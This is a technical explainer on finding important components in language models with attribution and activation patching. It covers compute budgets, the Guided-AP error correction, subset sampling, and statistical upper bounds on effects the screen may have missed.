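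Their evidence for these recommendations is narrower than the table suggests. Measuring the true effect of every component takes a lot of compute, so they could test only a few prompt pairs and sets. All the models belong to one family, and the largest has 12 billion parameters. They did not check whether the top components matched those that researchers had identified in earlier work. They note that single neurons may not be the most meaningful units to search over. They also say the advice is best supported for short, focused prompts with the log probability of the next token as the metric. A pilot is a better guide than the table for a different kind of model, component or metric.

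### A complete budget for GPT-2 Small

Kramár and colleagues put a start-of-text marker before every prompt, which would make the running example 15 tokens long. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, and each has a query, key, value and output at every position, so there are 144 × 4 × 15 = 8,640 attention components. The model also has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, so there are 12 × 3,072 × 15 = 552,960 neuron components.

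Suppose the plan is to verify the top 200 components and then make 2,000 runs with random subsets. The table gives the price in forward passes, counting a backward pass as two and following the recommended version for each case:

| Item | Attention, 1 pair | Neurons, 1 pair | Attention, 120 pairs | Neurons, 120 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 4 | 4 | 480 | 480 |
| QK fix (upper limit) | 2 | – | 240 | – |
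| GradDrop | 24 | 24 | – | – |
| 200 verifications | 200 | 200 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| 2,000 subset runs | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| **Total** | **2,230** | **2,228** | **26,720** | **26,480** |
| Patching everything | 8,640 | 552,960 | 1,036,800 | 66,355,200 |

Patching every attention component on one prompt pair takes only about four times as much compute as the search. If a forward pass takes a tenth of a second, the search takes just under four minutes and the exhaustive run takes 14. The exhaustive run has no false negatives and needs no statistical bound, so it is the better choice for most purposes.

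The case is even clearer for the running example, where the two prompts differ at only five positions. Only 2,880 attention components can have an effect, so patching them all takes just 650 more passes than the search.

Patching every neuron on one pair takes 248 times as much compute as the search, or about 15 hours at the same speed. A patient researcher could do that once for a model this small. With 120 pairs, it would take 77 days, compared with about 44 minutes for the search. Patching every attention component also becomes unattractive with that many pairs, because it would take 29 hours.

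The subset runs account for 90 percent of the compute for a single pair. The screen and both corrections take only 30 passes in total, so leaving out GradDrop would save too little compute to be worthwhile. Whether the subset runs are worth doing depends on how many components remain. Using the same 2,000 passes for more verifications would cover another 23 percent of the attention components but less than 0.4 percent of the neurons, so only the subset runs can provide evidence about most of the neurons.

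With 120 pairs, verification becomes the largest part of the compute, again at about 90 percent, because each verified component needs a run on every pair. The number of subset runs stays at 2,000 because each run draws one pair at random. Variation between prompts may make more subset runs necessary for a useful bound, but even 10,000 would take less than half as much compute as verification.

The best way to reduce the number of passes for many pairs is therefore to verify in two rounds. Suppose the researcher screens the attention components and verifies the top 200 on 20 of the pairs, then measures the best 50 on the other 100. The first round takes 4,120 passes, including the screen and the QK fix. The second takes 5,200, including 200 to collect the clean and noise activations. With the subset runs, the total falls from 26,720 to 11,320. The final effects are also measured on prompts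 that the researcher didn't use to choose the components. The risk is that a component that matters on only a few pairs ranks too low in the first round to be included in the second.

The number of forward passes is only a rough guide to running time. In Gemma-2-9B, the screen took Zhang and colleagues nearly 0.3 seconds per layer, while exact measurements in the exhaustive run took between 4 and 9 milliseconds each. The screen therefore took as much time as 33 to 75 verifications, rather than the four that counting passes would suggest. On GPT-2 Small, a difference of that size would add the time of a few dozen verifications to a search that already makes more than 2,000 runs. For a search that verifies only 50 components, it could double the running time, so it is worth timing both stages on the actual hardware before dividing the budget.

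## Using exact measurements to correct the unmeasured components

Verifying a component replaces its estimated effect with a measured one, and the difference between the two is the screen's error for that component. Zhang and colleagues found that these errors follow patterns, so a few exact measurements can also improve the estimates for unmeasured components. Their method, Guided-AP, has one version for a single prompt and another for a large set of prompts.

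This idea is common in statistics. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) combines many easily obtained predictions with a few gold-standard measurements, uses the measurements to estimate how far off the predictions are, and adjusts the final result accordingly. In Guided-AP, attribution patching provides the predictions and activation patching provides the measurements.

### Patterns in the errors

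A component's *error* is its exact effect minus its estimated effect. If a few components account for most of the total error, measuring those few exactly removes most of it. For the average effects of Qwen3-8B's attention heads on factual completion, correcting 145 of the 1,152 heads cut the total error by 75 percent, so those heads must have accounted for at least three quarters of it.

Verifying the largest estimates removed less of the error for neurons on single prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, verifying these estimates, which covered less than 2 percent of a layer, removed about 35 percent of the error on subject–verb agreement, 12 percent on indirect object identification and 6 percent on factual completion.

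Errors on the same prompt often share a sign. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the neurons' errors had the same sign in 43 to 51 percent of prompt-layer pairs, depending on the task. When most estimates in a layer are slightly too high, subtracting a small constant from all of them brings most of them closer to the exact effects.

A component's error also tends to recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues split 50 prompts into two halves and compared the errors of the attention heads they had measured in both. The correlation between halves was about 0.8 for factual completion, 0.7 for indirect object identification and 0.6 for subject–verb agreement.

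### Correcting estimates on a single prompt

The single-prompt version works on one layer at a time. In the main experiments, the budget was 256 exact measurements per layer:

1. Measure a pilot of 64 components, drawn equally from eight groups of the ranking, as in the pilot check on a new model.
2. Compute the median of the 64 pilot errors.
3. Spend the other 192 measurements on the largest estimates outside the pilot.
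4. Add the median error to every estimate that is still unmeasured.

An invented example has nine components in three groups of three and a budget of five measurements. The pilot happens to draw the components at ranks 3, 5 and 8.

| Rank | Estimate | Exact effect | Error | Guided-AP result | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.00 | −1.60 | +0.40 | −1.60 (verified) | 0 |
| 2 | +1.20 | +1.50 | +0.30 | +1.50 (verified) | 0 |
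| 3 | −0.60 | −0.40 | +0.20 | −0.40 (pilot) | 0 |
| 4 | +0.40 | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.32 | 0.07 |
| 5 | +0.30 | +0.22 | −0.08 | +0.22 (pilot) | 0 |
| 6 | −0.20 | −0.32 | −0.12 | −0.28 | 0.04 |
| 7 | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | +0.02 | 0.02 |
| 8 | −0.05 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.14 (pilot) | 0 |
| 9 | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.06 | 0.11 |

The pilot errors are +0.20, −0.08 and −0.09, so the median is −0.08. Adding this median to the four unmeasured estimates leaves a total error of 0.24. Measuring the top five components instead would leave a total error of 0.34 at ranks 6 to 9. The correction makes the estimate at rank 9 worse, because its error has the opposite sign to the others.

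The example also shows why the pilot has to cover the whole ranking. The median error of the top five components is +0.20, and adding that to the other four estimates would raise their total error from 0.34 to 1.08. The mean of the pilot errors would not work either, because the large error at rank 3 pulls it up to +0.01. In Gemma-2-9B, correcting with the median lowered the error on indirect object identification by 17 percent compared with verification alone, but correcting with the mean lowered it by only 5 percent.

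Zhang and colleagues prove that the benefit has three parts. It equals the gain from the best possible common shift, minus the loss from estimating that shift with a small sample, minus the error that verification would have removed if the pilot had not used up some of the measurements. In the example:

- The best shift is −0.10, which would lower the total error of the four unmeasured components from 0.40 to 0.20, a gain of 0.20.
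- The pilot's shift of −0.08 lowers it only to 0.24, a loss of 0.04.
- The pilot measured the component at rank 8, whose error is 0.09, instead of the one at rank 4, whose error is 0.15. That costs 0.06.

The benefit is therefore 0.20 − 0.04 − 0.06 = 0.10, the difference between 0.34 and 0.24. If positive and negative errors were equally common and similar in size, no shift would help much, and the pilot would only take measurements away from verification.

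A small pilot is enough to estimate the median error. With $n$ pilot measurements, the probability that their median falls outside the range between the $(\tfrac{1}{2}-t)$ and $(\tfrac{1}{2}+t)$ quantiles of all the errors is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. For $n = 64$ and $t = 0.2$, this is 1.2 percent, so the pilot median is almost certainly between the 30th and 70th percentiles. The bound does not depend on the number of components, so it is the same for a layer of 1,000 neurons and one of 25,000. Dividing the list into groups matters less, since in Gemma-2-9B a pilot drawn at random from the whole layer worked just as well.

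### Results on single prompts

The table shows how much lower the average error was with Guided-AP than with verification of the largest estimates for the same running time:

| Model | Indirect object | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17% | 18% | 14% |

Each figure covers three layers per model and up to 100 prompts, except that the figure for indirect object identification in Qwen3-32B uses only ten prompts. On Gemma-2-9B, the pilot's median achieved 96 to 97 percent of the benefit of the best common shift. For subject–verb agreement, the loss from displaced verification was only 1.4 percentage points.

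Rounding could produce a shared error, because every measured effect subtracts the same clean metric and a rounding error in that metric would shift all the effects equally. Zhang and colleagues checked this by recomputing the model's final readout in 64-bit precision. Scored against these more precise effects, the original estimates still had a lower error than verification alone, but the advantage shrank to 4 to 23 percent. When the pilot and verification also used the 64-bit readout, the advantage was 10 to 25 percent. Rounding therefore doesn't explain the shared error, but researchers measuring such small effects should compute the readout in high precision.

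A separate comparison on 30 prompts per task in Gemma-2-9B included verification in the order given by AtP\*. The errors are percentages of the total absolute effect of all neurons in the layer:

| Method | Indirect object | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching only | 1.47% | 1.83% | 1.40% | 0.3 |
| Verification in AtP order | 1.29% | 1.73% | 0.91% | 1.3–2.6 |
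| Verification in AtP\* order | 1.29% | 1.72% | 0.90% | 2.6–3.5 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 1.23% | 0.72% | 1.3–2.7 |
| Patching every neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53–125 |

Guided-AP had a 19 to 29 percent lower error than verification in AtP\* order and took less time, though average error hardly reflects the few large false negatives that GradDrop targets. A researcher could combine the two methods, but would have to use AtP\* only for the order of verification and add the pilot's median to the ordinary estimates. The AtP\* scores can't be shifted this way because GradDrop averages absolute values, which leaves the scores without a sign. Zhang and colleagues do not report testing this combination.

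The time saved depends on how accurate the estimates need to be. On the main set of prompts for indirect object identification in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP brought the error below 1 percent in 2.1 seconds per layer, while verification alone took 16.4 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, verification alone was faster, taking 0.4 seconds compared with 1.25 for Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP did not bring the error below 1 percent within its fixed budget.

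### Learning from many prompts

The version for many prompts calculates each component's usual error on some prompts and uses it to correct the estimates on others. Zhang and colleagues tested it on every attention head of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with three tasks, 50 learning prompts and 100 evaluation prompts. For each model and task, they made 1,600 exact measurements, 32 per learning prompt, on the heads with the largest estimates.

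These measurements can help a researcher choose which heads to verify on later prompts. Guided-AP fits a model that predicts the size of the error $e$ from the size of the estimate:

$$\log|e| \approx a\,\log|\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}| + \beta_i.$$

The slope $a$ is the same for all heads, but each head $i$ has its own intercept $\beta_i$, so a head with a history of large errors gets a higher prediction than another head with the same estimate. A head's intercept stays close to the overall intercept when it has few measurements, and moves halfway to the head's own average after five. On each new prompt, the program verifies the heads with the largest predicted errors instead of those with the largest estimates.

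The measurements can also correct the estimate of a head's average effect over a set of prompts. The program adds the mean of the head's signed measured errors to that estimate. This needs no exact measurements on the new prompts.

Choosing which component to verify depends on the size of the error, but correcting an average estimate also depends on the error's sign. Suppose one head's error is +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the other half, and another head's error is always +0.2. If only one head can be verified per prompt, verifying the first removes more error. However, the first head's average estimate is already right, while the second's needs a correction of +0.2. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size.

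### When signed corrections fail

The table shows how the correction changed the error of the average effects, compared with leaving the estimates alone:

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual completion | −75% | −79% |
| Subject–verb agreement | −19% | −25% |
| Indirect object | +5% | +52% |

The improvement on factual completion is large and statistically clear. The gains on subject–verb agreement could be due to chance. On indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction made the estimates much worse.

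Zhang and colleagues think selection bias may be the cause, because the method measures a head only on prompts where the head's estimate is large. Suppose a head's error is −0.6 on ten prompts where its estimate is large and +0.1 on the other 40. Its average error is −0.04, but the method computes a correction of −0.6 because it uses only the ten measured prompts. The corrected average is then off by 0.56, 14 times as much as before.

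*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) avoids this bias in selective measurement by choosing each case with a known probability and weighting the results to compensate. Guided-AP never measures a head on prompts where the head's estimate is too small, so weighting can't make up for the missing measurements. Choosing some of the heads at random would fix this, but would require more measurements on heads that hardly matter.

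The errors may also fail to carry over to differently worded prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) identified the most important edges in GPT-2 Small for individual subject–verb agreement prompts. The prompt templates fell into two groups whose important edges had almost no overlap. Half of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation prompts for indirect object identification used new templates or names, so some of the learned errors may no longer have applied. But the same kind of prompt mixture raised the error by only 5 percent in Qwen3-8B, so new wording alone is not a full explanation.

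Even with these problems, using the measurements to learn errors works better than averaging the measured effects directly. Direct averaging gave 6 to 15 times as much error in every combination of model and task, and was also worse than the uncorrected estimates. Selection affects these averages too, and the effects vary widely. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed exact effects for every edge in GPT-2 Small on indirect object prompts and found high variability between prompts from the same distribution.

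### How many prompts it takes to break even

Learning the correction takes time that could be spent on more verification. Suppose it adds 400 seconds, and one exact measurement takes 0.009 seconds, as Zhang and colleagues measured on Qwen3-8B. Those 400 seconds would allow about 440 extra verifications per prompt over 100 prompts, 44 over 1,000 prompts, or four over 10,000 prompts. To justify the added time, Guided-AP with 16 verifications per prompt has to outperform ordinary verification with about 460, 60 or 20 per prompt, respectively.

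At 100 prompts, ordinary verification always won. At 1,000 prompts, it was significantly better in 108 of 120 comparisons and learning was better in none. The next table gives the change in error at 10,000 prompts, again with equal total cost:

| Task | Qwen3-8B, 16 checks | Qwen3-8B, 128 checks | Qwen2.5-7B, 16 checks | Qwen2.5-7B, 128 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | −12% | −7% | +29% | −12% |
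| Factual completion | +20% | −2% | +18% | +2% |
| Subject–verb agreement | −3% | −4% | −2% | −3% |

The losses to ordinary verification on factual completion occurred even though errors recur most strongly on that task. The heads with the largest errors there are mostly the ones with the largest estimates, so ordinary verification already measures them. A variant called ProbeCal, which learns from second derivatives instead of exact measurements, lowered the error on factual completion by 31 and 35 percent with 128 checks. With 16 checks, it also did worse than ordinary verification.

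Where learning broke even at all, with either variant, it did so after 1,900 to 24,000 prompts with 16 checks per prompt, and after 900 to 15,500 with 128. Corrections to average effects broke even sooner, after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. These figures are projections from measured running times and the errors on 100 evaluation prompts. Most studies are much smaller. Kramár and colleagues' largest set had 120 prompt pairs, *When Attribution Patching Lies* used 35 to 280 prompts per task, and Wu and colleagues used samples of 1,000.

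### Effect sizes and top components

Guided-AP does little for a researcher who only wants to find the most important components. On single prompts, Guided-AP and ordinary verification both found nearly all of the top ten neurons. On many prompts, neither Guided-AP nor ProbeCal had an established advantage in finding the ten heads with the largest average effects. In one test on Qwen3-8B, ProbeCal lowered the average error by 11 percent, but the share of the top ten heads it found also fell, from 99.2 to 97.0 percent.

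A common shift is also far too small to correct a false negative. Suppose the absolute effects of the 14,336 neurons in a layer add up to 10 logits. An error of 1.3 percent is then 0.13 logits in total, or about 0.00001 logits per neuron. Shifting each estimate by about that much improves the total, but a neuron with an exact effect of 0.5 logits and an estimate of zero stays near the bottom of the ranking. The 64 pilot measurements would be more useful to this researcher as verifications, unless they are also used to check the screen on a new model.

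The single-prompt correction is useful for estimating how large the effects are across a whole layer, for example to compare how two layers spread a behaviour over their neurons. If the researcher has already measured a pilot from the whole ranking, the correction needs only a median and one addition per component. However, Zhang and colleagues tested it one layer at a time, and a separate pilot for each of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers would take 2,688 measurements per prompt. A single shift for the whole model would take fewer, but it couldn't correct layers whose errors have opposite signs.

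The signed correction can save a lot of compute when estimating average effects over thousands of prompts, but the results on indirect object identification show that it should be checked first. A researcher can measure a few dozen randomly chosen heads on a random sample of new prompts and compare the measured averages with both the corrected and the uncorrected estimates. The chosen heads need to include some that received a correction, since the others keep their original estimates and can't be used to test whether the learned signs were right.

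## Bounding the effects the screen may have missed

Any component that the search has not verified could be a false negative. The reliability score from *When Attribution Patching Lies* applies to one estimate at a time, so it can't rule out false negatives across the whole set. Random sampling can put upper bounds on how many important components remain unverified and on how large their effects are, but the two bounds need different kinds of sample.

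### A random audit

The simplest check is to patch a random sample of the unverified components, one at a time. In the running example, suppose the search has verified 1,000 of the 184,320 neurons at positions where the two prompts differ. The researcher sets an importance threshold of 0.1 logits per neuron, patches a random 300 of the remaining 183,320, and finds none above it.

If a share $\pi$ of the remaining neurons were important, the probability of drawing none of them would be $(1-\pi)^{300}$. For a share of 1 percent, this is 4.9 percent. The 95 percent upper bound is the share that makes the probability exactly 5 percent. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the general formula for early drug trials in which no patient has a harmful side effect:

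$$\pi_u = 1 - \alpha^{1/n},$$

where $n$ is the sample size and $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. They warn against concluding that a drug is harmless because a small trial found no harm.

With 300 measurements, the bound is 0.99 percent of the unverified neurons, so up to 1,821 important neurons could remain in GPT-2 Small. In a model with a million unverified components, nearly 10,000 could remain. The bound is roughly $3/n$ for $n$ measurements, so making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many. If only one important neuron remained, the researcher would have to patch 95 percent of the unverified neurons to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

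Another way to draw the sample is to divide the ranking into groups of equal size and take the same number of components from each, as in the pilot that Zhang and colleagues use, provided the groups contain only unverified components. The formula still gives a valid bound, because the sample is most likely to miss every important component when those components are spread evenly over the groups.

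### Patching random sets

An audit is inefficient for rare effects because each run measures only one component, whereas each run of subset sampling patches many. Kramár and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Draw a prompt pair at random, if there is more than one.
2. Put each component into the set with a small probability $p$, independently of the others.
3. Run the clean prompt with noise activations for every component in the set, and record the change in the metric.
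4. Repeat this $m$ times with new random sets.
5. For each component, take the average change over the runs that included it and subtract the average over the runs that left it out.

The estimate for component $n$ is therefore

$$\hat{I}_{\text{SS}}(n) = \bar{i}_+^{\,n} - \bar{i}_-^{\,n},$$

where the plus and minus signs stand for runs with and without $n$. Every other component is equally likely to appear in either group, so the other effects cancel on average.

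In the toy model, the search verified components 2 and 1 and missed component 3. Patching only component 3 changes the metric by −2.4, patching only component 4 changes it by −0.2, patching both changes it by −2.6, and patching neither leaves it unchanged. The average change is −2.5 over the two cases where component 3 is patched and −0.1 over the two where it isn't. The difference of −2.4 equals component 3's exact effect, although its gradient estimate was zero.

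This saves no runs when there are only two components. But with 183,320 neurons and $p = 0.01$, each run patches about 1,830 neurons and provides some evidence about each of those neurons.

### The additivity assumption

The toy example works exactly because no term in the metric contains two components. In general, subset sampling assumes that the effect of patching a set is close to the sum of the individual effects. To work out what happens when it isn't, Kramár and colleagues add a fixed interaction $\sigma_{nn'}$ for each pair of components that a run patches together. The expected estimate is then

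$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{I}_{\text{SS}}(n)\big] = I(n) + p \sum_{n' \neq n} \sigma_{nn'}.$$

The second term is the bias. When a run includes $n$, it also includes each other component with probability $p$, and each one included adds its interaction with $n$.

In the earlier example where either A or B is enough to produce a behaviour, noising either alone has no effect and noising both has an effect of −1, so their interaction is −1. With $p = 0.01$, the expected estimate for A is −0.01 instead of 0. One such interaction barely changes the estimate, but many weak ones can change it substantially. If a component with an effect of 0.20 has an interaction of −0.003 with each of 5,000 others, the bias is −0.15 and the expected estimate is only 0.05, regardless of the number of runs.

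A smaller $p$ reduces the bias, and it costs surprisingly little precision. On a single prompt pair with additive effects, the variance of a run's result is $p(1-p)\sum I(n)^2$. Dividing the runs into those with and without a component gives the difference a standard error of about

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sum I(n)^2}{m}}.$$

The probability $p$ has dropped out. With a smaller $p$, each component appears in fewer runs, but those runs contain less noise from other components. Each component still has to appear often enough for a statistical test to work. Kramár and colleagues used probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03 after finding that larger values consistently did worse, and they left smaller values for later research.

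### From estimates to an upper bound

The diagnostic for AtP\* uses subset sampling to test whether the ranking missed any components with large effects. It draws random sets only from the components outside the top $K$. For each of these components, the null hypothesis is that its absolute effect is at least $\theta$. This reverses the usual null hypothesis of no effect, because the researcher wants evidence that a large effect is absent.

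A one-sided Welch's t-test compares the two averages without assuming that both groups of runs have the same variance. Let $s_\pm$ be the standard deviations of the results and $c_\pm$ the numbers of runs in the two groups. The test statistic is

$$t_n = \frac{\theta - |\bar{i}_+^{\,n} - \bar{i}_-^{\,n}|}{\text{SE}_n}, \qquad \text{SE}_n = \sqrt{\frac{s_+^2}{c_+} + \frac{s_-^2}{c_-}},$$

and its degrees of freedom are approximately

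$$\nu_n = \frac{\big(s_+^2/c_+ + s_-^2/c_-\big)^2}{\dfrac{(s_+^2/c_+)^2}{c_+ - 1} + \dfrac{(s_-^2/c_-)^2}{c_- - 1}}.$$

The p-value is the probability that a t-distributed variable with $\nu_n$ degrees of freedom exceeds $t_n$. The null hypothesis covers both positive and negative effects, so the test uses whichever of $+\theta$ and $-\theta$ is harder to reject, which is the one closer to the observed difference.

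The program takes the largest p-value over all the remaining components. It then looks for the lowest $\theta$ at which this p-value is no more than 0.05. That value is the 95 percent upper bound on the largest missed effect. An equivalent calculation gives each component its own upper limit and takes the highest:

$$\theta_{95} = \max_n \Big( |\bar{i}_+^{\,n} - \bar{i}_-^{\,n}| + t_{0.95,\,\nu_n}\, \text{SE}_n \Big).$$

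Anyone programming this from the paper should correct two slips. The printed algorithm leaves out the number of runs $c$ in the formula for the standard deviation, which should be

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum i^2 - c\,\bar{i}^{\,2}}{c - 1}}.$$

For 40 runs with a mean of −0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the printed version gives 0.086. This error can only make the bound too high. The other error is in an appendix, which specifies the largest threshold with a p-value below the target. The p-value falls as $\theta$ rises, so there is no largest one. The main text correctly specifies the lowest.

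### Why the largest p-value is enough

Running 183,320 tests at the 5 percent level normally calls for a correction. If no neuron had any effect, ordinary significance tests would still flag about 9,000 by chance. The diagnostic doesn't need the correction because it makes only one claim, that every remaining effect is below $\theta$, and makes it only if every test rejects its null hypothesis.

Suppose the claim is false because one neuron has an effect of at least $\theta$. The researcher can make the false claim only if that neuron's test rejects, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. The other 183,319 tests also have to reject, so they cannot make the mistake more likely. Trying many values of $\theta$ doesn't raise the 5 percent limit either, because the final bound is too low only if the upper limit for the neuron with the largest effect is too low.

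Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Companies can use the same rule to show that a new version of a product does not worsen any of several measures by more than a set margin. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) confirms that these tests need no correction for the number of measures.

The disadvantage is low statistical power. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) gives the example of two independent tests whose null hypotheses are both true. The chance of rejecting both at the 5 percent level is only 0.25 percent, so the combined test is much more cautious than its nominal level. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions using a less strict level for each test to recover some power. That would be unsafe here, because with a single missed component the error rate can be as high as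 the level of that component's own test.

### An example with 4,000 subsets

Suppose the researcher makes 4,000 runs with $p = 0.01$, and the results have a standard deviation of 0.05 logits. Each neuron is in about 40 sets and absent from about 3,960. The standard error of its estimated effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05^2}{40} + \frac{0.05^2}{3{,}960}} = 0.0079.$$

With about 40 degrees of freedom, the test adds 1.68 standard errors, or 0.013 logits, to each neuron's observed difference. If the observed difference were zero, the neuron's upper limit would be 0.013. But the overall bound depends on the neuron with the highest limit, and among many thousands of neurons some will have large differences by chance. The table shows typical results if all the true effects are negligible and the standard error stays the same:

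| Unverified components | Largest chance difference | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.040 |
| 183,320 | 0.037 | 0.050 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.050 | 0.064 |

The large number of neurons raises the bound from 0.019 to 0.050 logits, half the importance threshold of 0.1. Adding more neurons would raise it slowly, because extreme chance differences are rare. Raising the confidence level to 99.9 percent increases the bound for the 183,320 neurons to only about 0.063. Halving the bound takes four times as many runs.

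The number of sets containing each neuron varies by chance. The least-sampled neuron will typically be in only about 15, which gives a standard error of 0.013, so the real bound will be slightly higher than the table shows. To avoid this variation, the program can put every neuron in exactly 40 sets by shuffling the neurons, dividing them into 100 equal sets, patching each set once, and repeating this 40 times.

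Leaving the verified components out of the sets makes the bound much lower. Given the standard deviation of 0.05, the squared effects of the remaining neurons add up to about 0.25. Including one verified neuron with an effect of 1 logit would raise that sum to 1.25 and more than double the standard error. The bound would then be about 0.11, too high to rule out an important neuron.

If the screen has missed a neuron with an effect of 0.2 logits, that neuron's estimated effect will be about 25 standard errors from zero, and the bound will be around 0.21. The researcher can therefore identify the neuron from the test, patch it exactly, add it to the verified list and make new subset runs without it.

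Reusing the old runs for the remaining neurons would weaken the guarantee. If two missed neurons both have an effect of 0.2 and the researcher removes the one with the higher upper limit, the remaining limit is too low whenever at least one of the two was. For two independent 95 percent limits, the chance of that is nearly 10 percent. The researcher should also fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the bound looks low enough favours samples that happen to give a low bound.

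### Results on Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues tried the diagnostic on Pythia-12B, leaving out the top 1,024 components in the AtP\* ranking. They plotted bounds at 90, 99 and 99.9 percent confidence for different numbers of runs, next to the true effects from exhaustive patching.

On a single prompt pair, AtP\* had missed a component with a fairly large effect, and the bounding method detected it reasonably early. Further runs cannot lower a valid bound below the size of a real effect. On a set of prompts, there was no large false negative, and the bound kept falling with more runs. Both results are what one would hope for, but they come from one model, and the paper plots them without listing the values.

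The diagnostic adds relatively little compute when verification covers many prompt pairs, because each subset run uses only one pair. Verifying 1,024 components on 120 pairs takes 122,880 runs, so 4,000 subset runs add 3 percent. If verification uses a single pair, it takes only 1,024 runs, and the diagnostic needs about four times as many.

When the screen uses a set of prompts, the bound applies to a component's signed average effect across them, so it does not limit the component's effect on any particular prompt.

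### The size and the number of missed effects

The Welch test bounds the size of the largest missed effect, but not the number of missed components. In the example, the bound would be between about 0.05 and 0.06 logits whether one missed neuron had an effect of 0.02 or 200 did. The random audit bounds this number for any threshold the researcher chooses beforehand, because it measures each sampled neuron's effect exactly. If none of the 300 sampled neurons has an effect above 0.02, fewer than about 1,821 of all the unverified neurons do.

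The spread of the subset runs gives another limit on how many neurons can have an effect of at least 0.02. The runs' standard deviation implies that the squared effects add up to about 0.25, and each such neuron contributes at least 0.0004, so there can be at most about 630 of them.

| Method | Runs | Quantity it limits | Result in the example | Assumes additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | 300 | Neurons above 0.02 logits | Fewer than 1,821 | No |
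| Welch test on subsets | 4,000 | Largest effect of any neuron | Below 0.05 logits | Yes |
| Spread of subset results | The same 4,000 | Neurons above 0.02 logits | At most about 630 | Yes |

The limit from the spread is tighter, but it holds only for additive effects on a single prompt pair, and it has a few percent of sampling error. The audit requires only a random sample. A researcher who reports both the audit and the Welch test at 95 percent confidence can be at least 90 percent confident that both bounds hold.

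The audit also checks subset sampling, because 300 neurons now have both a subset estimate and an exact effect. The differences between the two values should centre on zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.008. A shifted average or a much wider spread would suggest that interactions are biasing the estimates.

### How additive are real models?

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, tested additivity on a large scale. They set random groups of weights to zero, fitted one score to each component, and used sums of these scores to predict the results for new random groups. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual results in two language models:

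| Model | Components | 1% removed | 2.5% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64,512 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Phi-2 | 55,552 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

At 1 percent, the sum of the scores explains about 79 percent of the variation in GPT-2 but only 44 percent in Phi-2. Some of the shortfall comes from errors in the fitted scores, so these figures probably understate how additive the models are.

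A result from an image classifier is more worrying for the diagnostic, which needs the effects of single components. When Shah and colleagues removed 5 percent of the filters in a ResNet-50, predictions from the fitted scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the results. Predictions from adding up the measured effects of removing each filter alone had a correlation of only 0.34. Scores that fit random groups well can therefore differ from single-component effects. This experiment removed weights instead of patching activations, and it removed 5 percent of the filters, compared with 1 percent of the components in the example, so the bias in a language model may be much smaller.

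A researcher can test for this bias by sampling at two probabilities. In the model with pairwise interactions, the expected estimate is linear in $p$. For the component with an effect of 0.20 and a bias of −0.15 at $p = 0.01$, the expected estimate is 0.05 there and −0.25 at $p = 0.03$. Extending the line back to $p = 0$ gives 1.5 × 0.05 − 0.5 × (−0.25) = 0.20, the true effect. With the same number of runs at each probability, the standard error of the extrapolated value is about 1.6 times that of a single estimate.

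### Skewed results

Welch's test also assumes that the results are roughly normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues inspected the data and found that this tended to be true. Additivity also predicts this for a single prompt pair, because each result is then the sum of many small effects.

The bound is less reliable for a set of prompts. Suppose a component has an effect of 6 on two of 120 prompt pairs and none on the others, so its average effect is 0.1. There is a 51 percent chance that none of the 40 runs containing it uses either of those two pairs. The bound could then be about 0.05, half the true average, despite its stated confidence of 95 percent. With 36,000 runs in total, the chance of missing both pairs falls to 0.2 percent.

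The screen is less likely to miss a component that matters on more of the indirect object pairs. For example, a component that responds only when one particular name is the right answer matters on 20 of the 120 pairs, and the chance that 40 runs include none of those 20 is less than 0.1 percent. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a bootstrap test, which resamples the observed results instead of assuming a normal distribution, may be more reliable, but it can't detect an effect that never appeared in the runs.

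### Components that matter only together

Even a perfectly accurate bound covers only the effects of individual components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) splits the effect of patching a set of components into individual effects and interactions that arise only when several components change together. Measuring components separately cannot reveal these interactions.

The effects missed by the screen can be large. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that disabling the eleven main and backup name-copying heads of GPT-2 Small together lowered the logit margin by 1.30, while the effects of disabling them one at a time added up to only 0.67. The effects of disabling a random set of the same size were approximately additive, which helps subset sampling because its sets are random.

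The interaction can also go the other way. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Disabling six important heads together produced only 17 to 24 percent of the sum of their individual effects. Disabling the top ten heads together produced 96 percent of the sum for one type of sycophancy and 127 to 148 percent for the other two.

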